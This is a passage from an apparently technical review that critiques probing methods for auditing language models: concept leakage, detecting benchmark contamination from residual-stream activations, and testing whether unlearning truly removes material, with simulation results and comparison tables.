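The results show that a model with leakage can still be corrected. The evidence that it remains interpretable is weaker. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models' final layers and found that an average of 4.3 were the same, nearly as many as between two training runs of the model without leakage. But 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the hybrid's gain of 26 percentage points must come from information outside the 22 concepts, so someone reading the top five concepts would not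 see what decided the cases behind that gain.

The definition also does not depend on what information leaked, so an auditor who finds leakage still has to identify that information. For example, if doctors' past decisions depended on patients' ethnicity, a model that encoded ethnicity in R could meet both conditions.

### Benchmark contamination

A model's score on a benchmark may reflect memory more than ability if the benchmark's questions were in its training data. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tries to detect this contamination from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model adds its output to.

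Here T is that vector at the last token before the answer, recorded at every layer. Y indicates whether an item comes from the suspect benchmark or from a reference set believed to be absent from the model's training data. Braun stops before the answer because a later vector could encode the model's estimate of whether the answer is correct, and the probe would then only detect the inflated score that was already known.

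Z is every difference in wording between the items a model was trained on and the items it was not. These differences alone can be enough to separate the two sets. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the items that models were trained on are older than the others, and a classifier separated the two with 86% accuracy without using the audited model.

One remedy is to train a second classifier on surface features such as length, spelling patterns and word embeddings, subtract its accuracy from the probe's at each layer, and take the largest difference. Braun tested this largest difference on simulated data in which the two sets differed in wording but the model had memorised nothing. The table also shows another statistic, the depth contrast.

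| Surface features | Accuracy of surface classifier | False positives, largest difference | False positives, depth contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% | 2% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% | 0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% | 2.5% |

Adding features gives the surface classifier more weights to estimate from the same items, so its accuracy falls and the difference grows. Taking the maximum over layers in every shuffle corrects for the search over layers but not for this bias, so Braun rejects the statistic.

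The depth contrast is a weighted sum of the probe's accuracies at different layers. The weights add up to zero, so subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from every layer doesn't change the result. If the probe is right 60% of the time at an early layer and 66% at a late one, the difference is 6 points regardless of the surface classifier's accuracy. The contrast is based on the idea that differences in wording are visible from the first layer, while signs of memorisation appear only after the network has processed the text.

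This assumes that differences in wording are equally easy to read at every depth. When Braun simulated differences that were 50% easier to read in later layers, the contrast had a false positive rate of 72%. In another simulation, the differences became harder to read, and the test could no longer detect anything.

The final protocol estimates this pattern from items the model has not seen. Braun sets aside half of the reference set, divides it by a surface property, and trains the same probes to tell the two groups apart. Any separation must come from the wording. Subtracting this placebo baseline gives

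adjusted contrast = Σ weight × (accuracy − placebo accuracy)

where the sum runs over layers. In the simulation with 72% false positives, the rate fell to 5%. Across six simulated settings it was between 3.3% and 8.3%. The highest value corresponds to 5 false positives in 60 datasets, which a perfect 5% test would reach or exceed about 18% of the time. The test detected planted signals with a probability of about 80% when they raised the probe's accuracy by one to two points between the first layer and the best one.

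### Shuffling without refitting

Braun's p-value comes from shuffling the labels "suspect" and "reference" among items and refitting the probes, which would normally take hours. The protocol avoids this by using ridge regression, a linear method whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. The weights depend only on the activations and the division into training and test sets:

predictions = M × labels

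The matrix M is therefore the same for every shuffle, so the program computes it once and then refits the probe to each set of shuffled labels with one multiplication. For 1,000 items per set and 2,048 dimensions, computing M took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for ordinary refitting. This shortcut does not work for logistic regression, the more common probe.

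The shortcut requires that the strength of the ridge penalty not depend on the labels. Braun chooses the strength on an inner split of the training data, and if that choice uses the real labels, it has to be repeated for each shuffle.

A more serious weakness is that the shuffle does not condition on Z. Braun's null hypothesis is that the two sets are exchangeable given the surface features, but the test shuffles labels among all items, which also breaks their link with the wording. The placebo baseline has to correct for this, so the p-value is only as reliable as that baseline.

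### What the protocol found in real models

Braun first used two Pythia models to compare text from the Pile, a public training corpus, with text held out from it. None of the four comparisons was significant, with p-values between 0.94 and 1.00. The models had trained on the Pile text, usually about once, so a sensitive enough detector would have found it, but Braun treats the comparisons as negative controls that behaved as expected. The p-values also suggest that the baseline overcorrected, since an unbiased test would rarely produce four so close to 1.

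A better test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose training data included benchmark questions that Oren and colleagues had inserted. They chose these questions at random from a larger file, so the remaining ones make an ideal reference set. A surface classifier separated the two groups with only 51% accuracy.

| Copies of each question in training | Text given to the model | p, baseline treated as exact | p, baseline's variation included |
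|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 words | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | 7 words | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | 44 words | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | 7 words | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The only significant result was for 7 copies rather than 50, the opposite of what was expected. Braun traced it to the placebo baseline, which varied with the random division of the reference items. For this result, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled statistic. The combined standard deviation is therefore √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times that of the shuffled statistic alone, so a result 2.43 shuffled standard deviations from the average is only 1.47 combined standard deviations away. That raises the p-value from 0.0075 to about 0.07, close to Braun's simulated 0.0745.

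The correction was also unnecessary for this model. Because the training questions were chosen at random, an ordinary permutation test of the probe's accuracy would be valid without adjusting for wording. Braun's contrast was not significant without the adjustment either.

This model serves as a positive control. Braun describes it as having demonstrably memorised the questions, yet the protocol did not detect them even after 50 repetitions. A null result from the protocol is therefore not evidence that a model is free of contamination. An earlier activation probe by Liu and colleagues also did little better than chance on such models. It ranked an inserted question above a withheld one 54.0% of the time on a dataset inserted once and 51.9% of the time on another inserted twice.

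### What remains after unlearning

Unlearning methods alter a trained model so that it no longer produces certain material, such as private facts or dangerous instructions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the material remains in the activations. T is the hidden state at a given layer, and Y is the answer the model should have forgotten. The analysis does not condition on any Z.

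Their probe is a copy of the model's final decoder, the part that turns a hidden state into a score for each possible next token. They attach it to an earlier layer, train it on 80% of the forgotten questions and answers, and use it to generate answers to the other 20%. The probe can therefore recover a whole answer, whereas earlier audits only tested whether a probe could pick the right option from a list.

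One audit covered seven unlearning methods, including the auditors' own, on three benchmarks: facts about invented authors, news articles, and hazardous biology. On all three, probes reportedly recovered more of the material from intermediate layers than the models revealed in their output. In one example, a model altered by the unlearning method NPO answered 2004, but a probe on a late layer produced the correct answer, 2005.

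On the biology benchmark, a method called RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy (31.2%, compared with about 42% for two other methods), which suggested that it had removed the most information. But it leaked more than those two methods when the probe could generate free-form text.

The theoretical part of the paper explains how activations can carry information that the output lacks. If moving along some direction in the hidden state raises every token's score by the same amount, the token probabilities do not change, so the output carries no information about what that direction encodes.

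This intuition is sound, but the accompanying theorem bounds the mutual information between the output and the correct answer, given the prompt, which does not measure forgetting. For a deterministic network with random sampling at the end, this quantity is always zero, because the prompt fixes the hidden state and the sampling does not depend on the correct answer. It is zero whether the model recites the secret or never learned it. The theorem also assumes random variation in the hidden state that such a network does not have.

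A related weakness of the experiment is that Reisizadeh and colleagues report no permutation test and no comparison with a model that never saw the material. A question usually determines its answer, so the relevant measure is again how easily a probe can extract the answer, and part of the probe's success may come from its training. The author benchmark has 400 questions about 20 authors, so a split by question would leave about 16 questions per author in the training set. A probe could learn an author's background from those and use it on the remaining four.

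Shuffling the held-out answers among the questions would test whether the probe's answers fit their questions better than chance, but it would not show where the information came from. To investigate that, researchers could train the same model without the data about the 20 authors and attach the same probes. Any difference in the probes' scores would be better evidence of incomplete forgetting. The news test would also need more questions, because 20% of 100 is only 20.

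### Learning the material again

Reisizadeh and colleagues also briefly trained the unlearned models on a small part of the material they were meant to forget. On the news articles, unlearning with NPO had cut a score for verbatim reproduction from 56.3 to 0.3, and 75 steps of this training raised it to 41.5. This fast recovery suggests that much of the material had remained in the model. But the extra training also teaches the model the material, since models unlearned with two other methods ended at 73.2 and 78.9, well above the original model's score.

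PARS, the paper's own method, trains the model to defeat probes at several layers. The model then recovered only to 26.8, compared with 41.3 under SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. That is a reduction of 35%, although the paper claims 61% elsewhere. Defeating the type of probe that PARS trained against would not show that the information is gone, since a different type of probe, or a probe at another layer, might still find it.

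### How the audits compare

| Audit | Treatment of what is already known | Reference for "nothing there" | Check with a known signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parisini and colleagues | Subtracts the true concept's information | Hard models, with scores near zero | Models that do badly under intervention |
| Makonnen and colleagues | Estimates the conditional mutual information | Zero in theory | Artificial data with 30 levels of leakage |
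| Braun | Subtracts a placebo baseline | Freely shuffled labels | Planted signals (detected) and inserted questions (missed) |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | None | The model's own output | The original model before unlearning |

Only Makonnen and colleagues estimate the conditional quantity, but they don't test whether it differs from zero. Braun runs a significance test, but with a shuffle suited to testing unconditional dependence. Parisini and colleagues offer scores for comparing models, and their checks support that use more strongly than they support treating any single score as a measure of leakage.

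Some checks with known signals also reveal more than others. Braun's simulations suggested that the protocol worked, but only a test on the model with deliberately inserted questions showed that the protocol could miss real memorisation. In the unlearning study, a probe recovered the answers from the original model, where the material was certainly present. To interpret a low score after unlearning, researchers would also need the probe's score on a model that had never seen the material.
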